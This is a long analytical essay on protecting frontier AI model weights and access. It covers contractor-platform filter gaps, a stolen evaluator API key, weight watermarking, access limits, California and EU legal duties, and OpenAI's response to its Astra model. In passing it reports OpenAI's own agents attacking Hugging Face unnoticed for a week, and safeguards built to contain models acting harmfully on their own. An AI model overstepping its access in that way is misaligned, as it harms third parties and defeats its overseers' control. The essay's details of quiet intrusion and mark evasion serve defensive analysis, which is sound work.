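The same Risk Report disclosed a larger failure on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. Anthropic has run filters against biological-weapons requests on its strongest models since May 2025, but the filters did not cover any traffic from these platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

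The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking conversations and from recording what they flagged, so no reviewer saw a warning. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers its safety policy covers. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

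To check whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations. They found no clear misuse, though a few conversations could have served both harmless and harmful purposes.

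This is reassuring about the ordinary contractors but less so about the red-teamers. Someone looking for dangerous answers would have done best to get hired as a red-teamer, whose job is to ask for them. Staff read only 30 of the red-teamers' conversations. A random sample of that size would have missed all the misuse about 4% of the time if one in ten conversations had been misuse, and 55% of the time if one in fifty had been. The review also depended on Claude Sonnet 5 to flag the right conversations.

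Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it thought the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered. It raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because its February report had not considered these platforms.

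Some of the exchanges probably involved unreleased models, mainly because developers collect ratings largely to train models they have not yet released. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) also reports that the platforms were used to rate answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, two months after the gap closed. Clubic does not date the ratings, but any made during the gap involved unreleased models. The API key incident on the same platforms gave access to Mythos Preview, though outside the contractors' assigned work. There is no public figure for how many of the 133 million exchanges involved unreleased models.

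A developer can give contractors a lot of access to its models in ordinary business. Alibaba's operators needed thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect 151 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic's contractors generated nearly as many with the company's permission, or about 2,660 each. Four average contractors who saved their work would have had more than 10,000 exchanges between them, which might already be enough for distillation.

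### A stolen key at METR

Attackers also stole an API key from the evaluator METR and used it to consume AI credits worth about $600,000, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). A later campaign against METR failed to reach its internal data.

METR tests models both before and after release, so the seriousness of the theft depends on which models the key gave access to. If it worked only for models already on sale, the attackers got for free what they could have bought. Either way, $600,000 in credits is enough to matter for distillation. At Fable 5's output price, it buys 12 billion tokens, or 1.2 million transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, though the attackers probably got fewer because they would also have spent credits on input. Evaluators need large budgets to run long tests, and anyone who steals an evaluator's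 key can spend that budget.

### Why quiet thefts are missing from the list

In the cases where outsiders obtained a model without authorization, they revealed it themselves or someone else reported them. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu published the files, and the Discord group demonstrated Mythos Preview to a journalist. Anthropic learned of the stolen access from an outside tip. The exception is the missing filters, a problem Anthropic found itself, but only after eleven months.

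An intelligence service would try to keep its thefts secret. Suppose that one in twenty becomes public. If there had been five thefts, the chance that the public would know of none is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With ten, it is 60%. The lack of confirmed state thefts is therefore only weak evidence against a few having happened.

Lindner told Fortune that if a random online forum could get into Mythos, China already had. He is right that the route needed no rare skill. A state could have recruited a contractor or had one of its own people hired, and the hackers who stole from Mercor could have sold it the same clues about addresses. But he offered no evidence that China got in, and the group's success doesn't show that anyone else used the same route. If a state got in this way, it could use the model for only two weeks, because the route gave no access to the weights.

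The group's caution shows that a careful intruder can escape notice with little effort. The group avoided hacking tasks that would have looked suspicious coming from contractors hired to rate answers. A state could have asked the model to check source code for flaws a few files at a time and mixed these requests with ordinary programming work.

### Marking each copy

Mistral used a watermark, a hidden change that identifies whose copy has leaked. A developer can make such a mark by slightly changing many weights. For each recipient, it generates a secret random list of pluses and minuses, one for each of *n* chosen weights. It then raises each weight with a plus by a tiny amount *d* and lowers each weight with a minus by *d*.

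When a copy turns up online, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones. For each recipient, it then reverses the sign of the difference wherever that recipient's list has a minus, and averages the results. The average is *d* for the recipient whose copy leaked, because every difference becomes +*d*, and close to zero for anyone else, because the pluses and minuses mostly cancel out.

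The mark can survive compression. Rounding the weights to fewer bits adds an error to each of them, but the errors are mostly unrelated to the list, so they shrink as the developer averages over more weights. If *σ* is the typical rounding error, the strength of the match is

*z* = *d* × √*n* / *σ*

With a million marked weights and changes 1% as large as the rounding error, *z* is 10, meaning the average is ten times as large as chance would typically produce. That leaves no real doubt, even if the developer checks thousands of recipients.

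A leaker who wants to hide the mark has to disturb all the weights, since only the developer knows which ones carry it. To bring *z* down from 10 to 2, the total error on each weight would have to be five times the original rounding error, which would probably make the model noticeably worse. If two recipients averaged their copies, *z* would fall to about 5 for each of them, which is still enough to identify both. Further training might remove the mark, but it takes more skill and computing power than uploading a file.

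If Meta had marked each researcher's copy of LLaMA, it would probably have known within days whose copy had leaked, and some researchers might have guarded their files more carefully. But the marks would not have helped Meta recover the files or tell whether a researcher had posted them on purpose or been hacked. Marks also don't always deter people. The employee who leaked Miqu did so even though the copy was marked, but may not have known about the mark.

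Marks also don't help against a thief who never publishes the stolen file, because the developer needs the file to check it for marks. The developer can partly address this by training the model to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase. If a rival sold access to the stolen model, the developer could send the phrase and look for the reply. This would not work against a state that ran the model on its own isolated computers, because the developer would have no way to send the phrase.

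### Narrower permissions and unpredictable addresses

A simpler remedy for leaks of access is to make each key work only for the models its holder needs. The contractors could use Mythos Preview because the system that received their requests accepted a key unrelated to their assigned work. If the system had checked each request against a list of models allowed for that key, the group would have received only an error message, even after guessing the right address. This takes little effort, but someone must keep the lists up to date, and the check must not depend on the vendor's own software. The Next Web similarly described the incident in April as a failure at the gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendor's.

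Fewer people should also have keys to unreleased models. If each person has a one in 10,000 chance per year of trying to steal, the rate used earlier, the chance that at least one of 50,000 contractors tries in a given year is over 99%. If only 1,000 of them worked with unreleased models, it would be about 10%. The developer would get fewer ratings of its newest models, or wait longer for them, but the other 49,000 contractors could still rate released models. Most contractors also don't need open-ended conversations for every task. Someone who only chooses the better of two prepared answers cannot steer the model towards a forbidden subject.

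A spending limit would have reduced the loss at METR. If the key had stopped working after $50,000 until a staff member renewed it, the attackers could have used at most a twelfth of what they did. Such a limit would sometimes halt long tests overnight until someone approved more spending, so an evaluator would want to set it just above each test's likely cost.

An unpredictable address is an easy additional safeguard. If a developer puts a model's name in its address, the address is easy to guess, especially for someone who has seen those of earlier models. A random 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a program trying a million a second would need about 5 × 10²⁴ years on average to find the right one. With random codes, the data stolen from Mercor would not have helped anyone guess the address, because the codes follow no pattern. But addresses are hard to keep secret,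 because programs store them in settings and logs, and any contractor who legitimately uses the model could pass its address on. An unpredictable address can therefore only supplement a check on the key.

### Auditing vendors and testing every route

A developer can also inspect its vendors' hiring, passwords and software before sending them work. An audit would very likely have found the weak screening that Anthropic described, since the auditors would only have had to ask how each vendor checks its recruits. It would have been less likely to prevent the break-in at Mercor, because the attackers got in through a free program that someone else had compromised, and a vendor can install a compromised update after passing an inspection. But auditors could have asked Mercor to delete information it no longer needed about clients' systems, which would have left the hackers less to take.

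Written rules are weak evidence of what contractors do. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* cites documents, reported by 404 Media, showing that some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Mercor, which supplies some of them, told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models for the work. One contractor said that colleagues do so "all the time" and that many get caught. A contractor who pastes a model's answers into another company's chatbot also discloses them to that company. If people break a rule that can get them fired within days, a developer should not rely on a confidentiality clause to protect an unreleased model.

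Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach, while two of the OpenAI contractors who spoke to 404 Media in September still worked for the company. A developer that drops a vendor loses trained reviewers, and it may not find a better replacement if only a few vendors can supply thousands of experts.

The filters were missing because one of Anthropic's own settings was faulty, so an audit of vendors would not have found the problem. Anthropic could have caught it with a program that sent a forbidden request through every route into the model once a day and checked that the filter blocked it and the log recorded it. Such a test would probably have exposed the gap on the contractor platforms in May 2025, provided that Anthropic had listed them as a route. Making the list would have been the harder part, since Anthropic had not counted the platforms among its risks even in February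 2026. One way to make the list is to trace every source of requests to the computers that run the model, which also finds routes that nobody remembers setting up.

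## When stronger protection becomes compulsory

Encrypting checkpoints, restricting access keys and auditing vendors are mostly voluntary precautions. But since 2025, California and the European Union have required some protection of model weights by law, and the largest developers have published policies that promise more. Depending on the law or policy, the duty begins when a company trains a large enough model, when tests reveal a dangerous ability, when staff start using the model, or when outsiders do. A duty that begins at release cannot prevent an earlier theft, so when a duty starts matters as much as how much protection it requires.

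### Duties that start with training

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, regardless of what it can do. Its duties concerning model weights apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

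These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum for those practices, so a company that promised little and kept to it could comply while protecting its weights badly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted agencies to be able to set standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them (*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025).

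Only California's Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a little over 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Outsiders also can't see whether a developer guards its weights as promised. The law partly makes up for this lack of visibility by protecting employees who deal with safety incidents and report violations. If one of these employees knew that checkpoints were stored on an unapproved server, contrary to the published framework, they could tell the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

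A computation threshold has a practical advantage over a test of ability, because a developer knows before training how much computation it plans to use. The law protects a model's weights only after the model passes the threshold, but a large run passes it early. A run that uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate over 60 days passes it on day 12, when its checkpoints are probably still weaker than the best open-weight models.

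The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a voluntary Code of Practice spells out what this involves, though companies may show compliance in other ways.

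Under the Code, a company must finalize its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. If it knew from the start of training that it would pass the threshold, the framework would be due about six weeks into the run. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the Code's security measures, which are much more specific than California's. They include a register of every device and location that stores the weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, limits on output, and background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access. The register would help find forgotten copies of the weights, which encryption and egress limits cannot do.

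The Code lets a company replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, and phase measures in as the model's capabilities grow. The company also chooses which attackers to defend against, but it must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers it expects. A leading developer could hardly claim to expect no attacks by states, but the Code does not require it to be able to stop them.

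The EU duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The Commission's authority over models before release is less clear. The Code covers a model's whole life, including its development, but Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a developer sells a model in Europe, the Commission can ask how it protected the weights beforehand. It may have no authority over a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never intended to sell. California's law, by contrast, applies to a developer from the start of training, whether or not a release follows.

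New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general can bring cases under it. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the version the legislature first passed over California's law, because it required "reasonable" safety protocols and cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court could have held a company to that standard regardless of what the company's own framework promised. New York revised the Act before finalising it in 2026, so the comparison may no longer hold. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI, in SB 315.

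### What counts as "unreleased"

California's phrase "unreleased model weights" is ambiguous because the law defines "deploy" but not "release". If "unreleased" describes the model, the duty ends when customers can use it. If it describes the weights, the duty lasts until the developer publishes them, so it still covers Claude Fable 5, whose weights remain secret although anyone can buy access. The longer duty fits the law's purpose better, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a developer's "storage" of a model, and a thief can misuse stored weights after launch as well as before.

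The EU Code avoids this problem by requiring companies to protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Shelved or deactivated models therefore stay covered for as long as a copy exists, provided the Act applies to them at all.

The Code, however, exempts any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. The security rules therefore apply from when a model overtakes the best open-weight model until an open-weight model overtakes it. If a checkpoint passes the best open-weight model three months before release and open-weight models catch up four months after release, the duty lasts seven months, as long as the thief's lead in the earlier calculation. When one model has overtaken another is hard to tell in practice, because an open-weight model may lead at one task and trail overall, as Moonshot says of Kimi K3. The Code does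 not explain whether "inferior" means inferior on average or in every dangerous skill.

### Duties to tell the government

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Giving the model to outside companies for their own use counts as deployment, so even a limited release of this kind requires the report. Sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a developer can give thousands of contractors access for that work without publishing the report.

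Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Recent periods of internal use before release have been shorter than that, so a developer could release a model without a summary falling due during its internal use. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before its limited release, and a 42-day period has about a 46% chance (42/91) of containing a quarterly deadline.

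The largest gap is in the reporting of theft. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to tell California. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for first reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, and its examples include the removal of model weights. From January 2027 California will publish annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but a summary that lists no weight thefts would be little evidence that none have happened.

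### What companies promise, and can take back

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bases security requirements on a model's dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" needs controls while it is still in development, including encryption, strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring, outside audits, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI does not state how strong an attacker these controls should withstand. The framework has no finished list of controls for a "Critical" model, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones.

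OpenAI can change these promises, and it calls the framework a living document. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, but the board can reverse them. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than that competitor.

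SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable. To satisfy the law, OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the California and EU requirements and lists encryption, monitoring, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights. OpenAI uses a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, for practices that may go beyond what the law requires. California could therefore penalise OpenAI for failing to encrypt its weights as described, but probably not for breaking its promise to halt development of a Critical model. A false public statement about catastrophic risk would still be illegal, whichever document it appeared in.

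Anthropic has already withdrawn a similar promise, to pause training models that became too powerful for it to control, in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could become less safe. This argument is weaker for weight security, because better protection lets rivals get ahead only to the extent that it slows the developer's research. Anthropic still has thresholds for dangerous abilities, and in May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 security measures to a model before establishing that the model needed them.

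Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers directly to RAND's security levels. Its September 2025 version recommended protection of about SL2 for most of the dangerous abilities it tracked, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Google presented these as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's precautions achieve little if others leave equally capable models exposed. This leaves Google room to adopt weaker protection if its competitors do.

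| Rule | What starts the security duty | Who can enforce it | How a company can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, for companies above $500 million in revenue | California's Attorney General | By revising its framework and publishing the reasons within 30 days |
| EU AI Act and Code | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations, with measures phased in as capabilities grow | The European Commission | By substituting equivalent measures or complying outside the Code |
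| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A High rating, or an actual or forecast Critical rating | OpenAI's leadership and board | By revising the framework |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Anthropic | By revising the policy, as in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Google | By revising the framework |

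### OpenAI's measures for Astra

OpenAI had to apply its Critical rules for the first time in August 2026. Tests over a few days had shown large gains in GPT-6 Astra's coding and hacking skills, and on the evening of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The next day it announced this conclusion, along with stronger protection and encryption for the weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The administration was still working out its own process for evaluating models before release.

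OpenAI tightened security when it suspected that Astra met the threshold for the rating, and took another 25 days to confirm it. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that material from the test might have contaminated the result. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it combined previously unknown flaws in them into working attacks. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. If it had waited for this evidence, Astra would have spent those 25 days under the old controls.

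OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold until engineers moved them to environments that met the new standard. Safety and alignment work went first. Jobs that run model-written code now need stronger isolation, and OpenAI redesigned its network so that a break-in at one job would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal systems. These measures were mainly meant to contain misbehaving models, but they would also hinder human intruders.

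OpenAI acknowledged that these measures were very costly and delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, had told a security conference in the first week of August that OpenAI had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls, and it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, before it had confirmed the rating. OpenAI could argue that its 7 August finding was only provisional, and that it set new standards before letting work continue. But it had published no Critical standard that outsiders could check this against. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update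 the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical models.

When OpenAI confirmed the rating, it said its safeguards had to cover both malicious people using Astra and Astra taking harmful actions on its own. It did not list theft of the weights, although most of the safeguards work only while OpenAI runs the model. The encryption and weight protection that OpenAI announced on 7 August address theft directly, but it has not published which attackers they are meant to stop. It began the rollout on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating.

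### Why test results come too late

A developer can test a checkpoint only after saving it. If the test reveals a dangerous ability, the checkpoint has already been stored under whatever protection applied before, and earlier checkpoints with much the same ability may have been too. Stronger encryption afterwards does not protect a copy that someone has already taken.

Suppose a developer tests its newest checkpoint every *k* days, takes *t* days to run and interpret the tests, and then needs *r* days to move the weights to stronger protection. A new ability appears, on average, halfway between two tests, so the weights stay under the weaker protection for about

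*E* = *k*/2 + *t* + *r*

days. With a test every 28 days, a week to interpret it and three weeks to move, *E* is 42 days. Testing every week shortens the exposure to 31.5 days, and so does moving the weights twice as fast. If the stronger environment is ready in advance and the move takes one day, the exposure falls to 22 days even with monthly tests, or 11.5 with weekly ones.

OpenAI has not disclosed when the first Astra checkpoint with Critical abilities existed, so nobody outside the company can calculate *E* for Astra. The pauses only partly reduced the exposure, because a paused job has no running model for an intruder to reach, but its checkpoints stay in storage until someone moves, encrypts or deletes them.

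Tests can also underestimate a checkpoint's abilities. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound because users may find better ways to draw those abilities out. A skilled thief could also train a stolen checkpoint further, so one that scored just below a threshold may later exceed it. OpenAI dealt with this sensibly by applying its strictest controls to all work on Astra and on cyber models, regardless of each version's score.

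### Forecasts, early tests and protection by default

A developer can reduce the delay by acting before the tests are finished. OpenAI's framework covers models it forecasts will reach the Critical level, and lets the company test a checkpoint of its choice during development. The EU Code calls for companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds their next risk threshold. If they can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, they must address it before proceeding.

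A developer has to allow for forecast errors when deciding when to move to stronger protection. Suppose the move takes 21 days, and forecasts of when a model will cross the threshold are typically wrong by 30 days in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, a developer that wants a 95% chance of being ready has to start about 70 days before the predicted date, which allows 21 days for the move and a margin of 49. On average, it then works under the stricter rules for 49 days before it needs them. Jumps in ability make forecasts less accurate, and Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements that Anthropic had not aimed at hacking.

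Quick automated tests during training are a useful check on the forecast. The Code requires them at points the company chooses, such as after a certain amount of computation. Because protection lags behind the test, the developer should set the alarm below the real threshold. For an exposure of 42 days, the margin would be about six weeks' worth of progress. Some alarms would be false, and researchers would then work under tighter controls on a model that did not need them.

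The simplest approach is to train every large model in an environment that already meets the standard for a dangerous one, much as RAND suggested protecting potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. This slows research on models that turn out to be harmless, but it avoids rebuilding the environment in the middle of a project. Such a rebuild left many Astra jobs on hold in August.

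*AI Security Priorities* estimated that reaching SL3 or SL4 would take a year or more, far longer than the warning a test during training can give. Protection by default is therefore the only one of these methods that can work for larger improvements in security. Planned computation gives earlier notice, because companies have to order chips and schedule large runs well ahead. California and the EU already use computation to decide which developers have duties, but neither uses it to require a fixed level of weight security. A rule that did so would require a developer to finish the work before training began, and would sometimes protect a model that nobody wants to steal.

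## Dividing security effort between unreleased and released models

A developer has a limited number of security engineers, and its researchers will put up with only so many obstacles, so it has to choose which models to protect most strictly. One proposal is to concentrate security effort on the period before deployment, when a stolen model is usually worth most, and to relax security once customers can buy access.

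### Who comes near this proposal

In January 2025, METR argued that training a model is harder to undo than releasing one. A developer can end misuse by taking a model off its API or stopping staff from using it, but the weights stay in storage, where somebody can still steal them. METR therefore wanted developers to put more emphasis on security before release. It did not suggest taking that effort from released models, and its argument applies equally to them because their weights are also in storage.

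A commentary in AI Frontiers argued that to overtake the leading developers rather than follow them, a rival state would have to steal internal models "hot off the GPU racks" instead of waiting for their release. It proposed standards that become stricter as models become more capable, whether or not the models are on sale.

The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which builds on the work of Delaney and colleagues, goes furthest by calling for "differential security". Under this approach, a developer identifies the internal models that pose more risk than its best public model and gives them a stronger default security standard. That standard should withstand attacks by at least the leading cyber institutions that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop. The developer would first list all its internal models, including those that do not refuse harmful requests and those that researchers have deliberately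 trained to misbehave. An automated check would then select the models that need a full risk assessment, which would consider their abilities, their access to internal systems and what a thief could do with them.

The essay recommends that companies try stronger measures on internal models before extending them to everything else. None of the three would lower the protection of released models, so the full proposal needs its own arguments.

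### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has one unreleased and one released model, and a fixed number of units of security effort to spend each week. One unit is whatever amount of work halves the weekly chance that somebody steals a model. If the developer spends *u* units on the unreleased model and *r* on the released one, the expected weekly loss is

*p* × (*A* × 2⁻ᵘ + *B* × 2⁻ʳ)

where *p* is the weekly chance of theft without any protection, and *A* and *B* are the values of the unreleased and the released model to a thief.

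A little extra effort removes the same proportion of the expected loss from either model, so it does most good on the model with the larger expected loss. The developer should keep moving effort to that model until the two losses are equal, which happens when

*u* − *r* = log₂(*A*/*B*)

In the earlier example, a model was worth about three times as much to a thief at the end of training as on release day. The base-2 logarithm of three is about 1.6, so the unreleased model should get about 1.6 more units of effort a week than the released one. If the developer has less than that, all of it should go to the unreleased model. The developer should split any effort beyond the first 1.6 units equally between the two.

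The table compares three ways of dividing the budget. Losses are measured relative to the expected loss from the released model when nobody protects it. Without any protection, the expected loss is 1 for the released model and 3 for the unreleased model, for a total of 4.

| Units a week | Best split (unreleased / released) | Loss with the best split | Loss with an equal split | Loss with everything spent on the unreleased model |
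|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 2.3 / 0.7 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 6 | 3.8 / 2.2 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 5.8 / 4.2 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Spending the whole budget on the unreleased model is the best choice when the budget is very small but a bad one when it is large, because the unprotected released model still loses 1 however much the developer spends on the other. An equal split is never far from the best division. At any budget above 1.6 units, its losses are about 15% higher, which the developer could offset by spending another 0.4 units a week. An equal split is therefore better if working out which model deserves more, and moving people and machines accordingly, would take more than 0.4 units a week.

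The budget also isn't fixed. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that AI companies could do much more and that the government should require it, according to Free Press Journal. In the example, raising the budget from six units to seven reduces the loss under the best split by 29%, while switching from an equal split to the best one reduces the loss by only 13%.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

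The threefold value is one of several plausible figures. The earlier estimates of the value of theft before release ranged from 1.25 to 7.56 times the value on release day, which would justify between 0.3 and 2.9 extra units. People who disagree widely about the value of early theft may therefore disagree much less about how to divide the effort.

The chance of theft may differ between the two models. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding a model's weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that a developer serves customers from rented chips and shared data centres in many places, where the same checkpoint stays for millions of requests, and classes this stage as high-risk. The paper proposes a defence for that stage, which gives its authors a reason to stress the danger, but a released model is still held at more sites than an unreleased one. If that made theft of the released model three times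 as likely at the same level of effort, it would cancel the threefold difference in value, and an equal split would be best.

Attackers' choices have the opposite effect. If they make twice as many attempts on the unreleased model because it is worth more, that model should get one more unit of security effort.

Shared systems weaken the case for dividing effort at all. AI Frontiers mentions that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Stricter storage rules for the most valuable of the 52 would not have prevented the leak. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models, knowledge that applies to both released and unreleased models.

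At the best split, a unit of effort that protects both models removes half of the total loss, compared with a quarter for a unit that protects only one. A shared measure, such as a better login system, is therefore worth choosing unless it takes more than twice as much effort as a measure for one model.

### Intruders who enter early and wait

The calculation treats each week's chance of theft as independent of the week before, but an intruder can break in when protection is weak and stay until there is a model worth stealing.

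*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Half of all intruders went unnoticed for at least 14 days. The median was 122 days for both espionage cases and North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

Some groups stay much longer. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes suspected Chinese hackers who remained undetected in American companies for 393 days on average. They hid a program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. One copy stayed silent until a date several months ahead. The hackers installed it after the victim began investigating them, so they were watching the investigation and planned to outlast it.

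Suppose intruders arrive at a steady rate and each stays for *D* days. An intruder is present during a window of *W* days if they arrive at any time from *D* days before it opens until it closes, so the share of those intruders who were already inside when it opened is *D*/(*D* + *W*). The time from the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 was 105 days. For a window of that length, the share is 12% for a typical intruder, 54% for a typical spy and 79% for an intruder as patient as the BRICKSTORM group. Starting to protect against break-ins on the first day of the window would be too late to stop most of the spies.

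These figures are rough because they leave out the best-hidden intrusions, which nobody found, and because an AI developer may watch its network more closely than a law firm does. But OpenAI did not know about its own agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026), and those agents were not trying to stay hidden for a year.

To steal a model, a thief has to gain access, which can happen at any time, and then copy the weights, which can happen only once they exist. A lab can therefore focus its measures against copying, such as approvals, egress limits and close monitoring, on its newest model, but it has to keep its measures against entry, such as vetting staff and repairing software, constant.

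A developer could also move each new model into a freshly built environment that no earlier intruder has touched. It would have to replace the passwords and keys too, because an intruder who had stolen the old ones could use them to enter the new environment. The BRICKSTORM group copied whole servers that held passwords and read the files without switching the copies on, so the security software on the copies never ran. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for longer than the usual 90 days, which would help because a developer that opens a window needs to look back further than that for intruders.

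### When a patient attacker strikes

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, analysed how long an attacker should wait. Their attacker holds one hidden resource for getting into a target, such as an unknown software flaw or a recruited employee. Using it may reveal it. Leaving it unused gives the target time to remove the weakness by chance. They described the resource with two probabilities:

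- Persistence (*P*) is the chance that the resource still works next year if the attacker does not use it.
- Stealth (*S*) is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker does.

The attacker knows what is at stake this year but not in later years, and has only a general idea of how often high stakes occur. The best policy is to strike whenever the stakes reach some threshold. If they reach it in a given year with probability *q*, and the average gain in such years is *G*, the resource is worth

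*V* = *qG* / (1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*))

where *w* is the value today of a gain of 1 next year. A low threshold raises *q* but lowers *G*, so the attacker looks for the threshold that makes *V* largest.

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, *w* is 0.9, Persistence (*P*) is 0.8 and Stealth (*S*) is 0.4. The attacker does best by striking on a three or higher, which happens in four years out of six. If the payoffs instead double with each face of the die, from 1 up to 32, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 8, which occur in only three years out of six. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that attackers should be patient when Stealth is low, Persistence is high and the largest stakes are rare. When the stakes never change, attackers should use the resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

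Copying model weights has low Stealth because terabytes have to leave the network. This favours saving a hidden way in for an exceptional model. But a leading developer almost always has a new unreleased model, and if these are all about equally valuable, the stakes hardly change and the thief has no reason to wait. Waiting makes sense only if a model as unusual as Mythos Preview seems likely to come along.

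Thieves may also know when the stakes will rise, which the paper's attacker does not. OpenAI, for example, warned of Astra's hacking abilities nearly four weeks before the rollout. Suppose a thief can steal a released model worth 1 now, or wait *k* months for an unreleased model worth 3, and treat *P* and *S* as monthly chances. Waiting yields 3*Pᵏ* on average. Striking now yields 1, plus 3*SPᵏ*⁻¹ from a possible second theft. Waiting is better if

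3 × *Pᵏ*⁻¹ × (*P* − *S*) > 1

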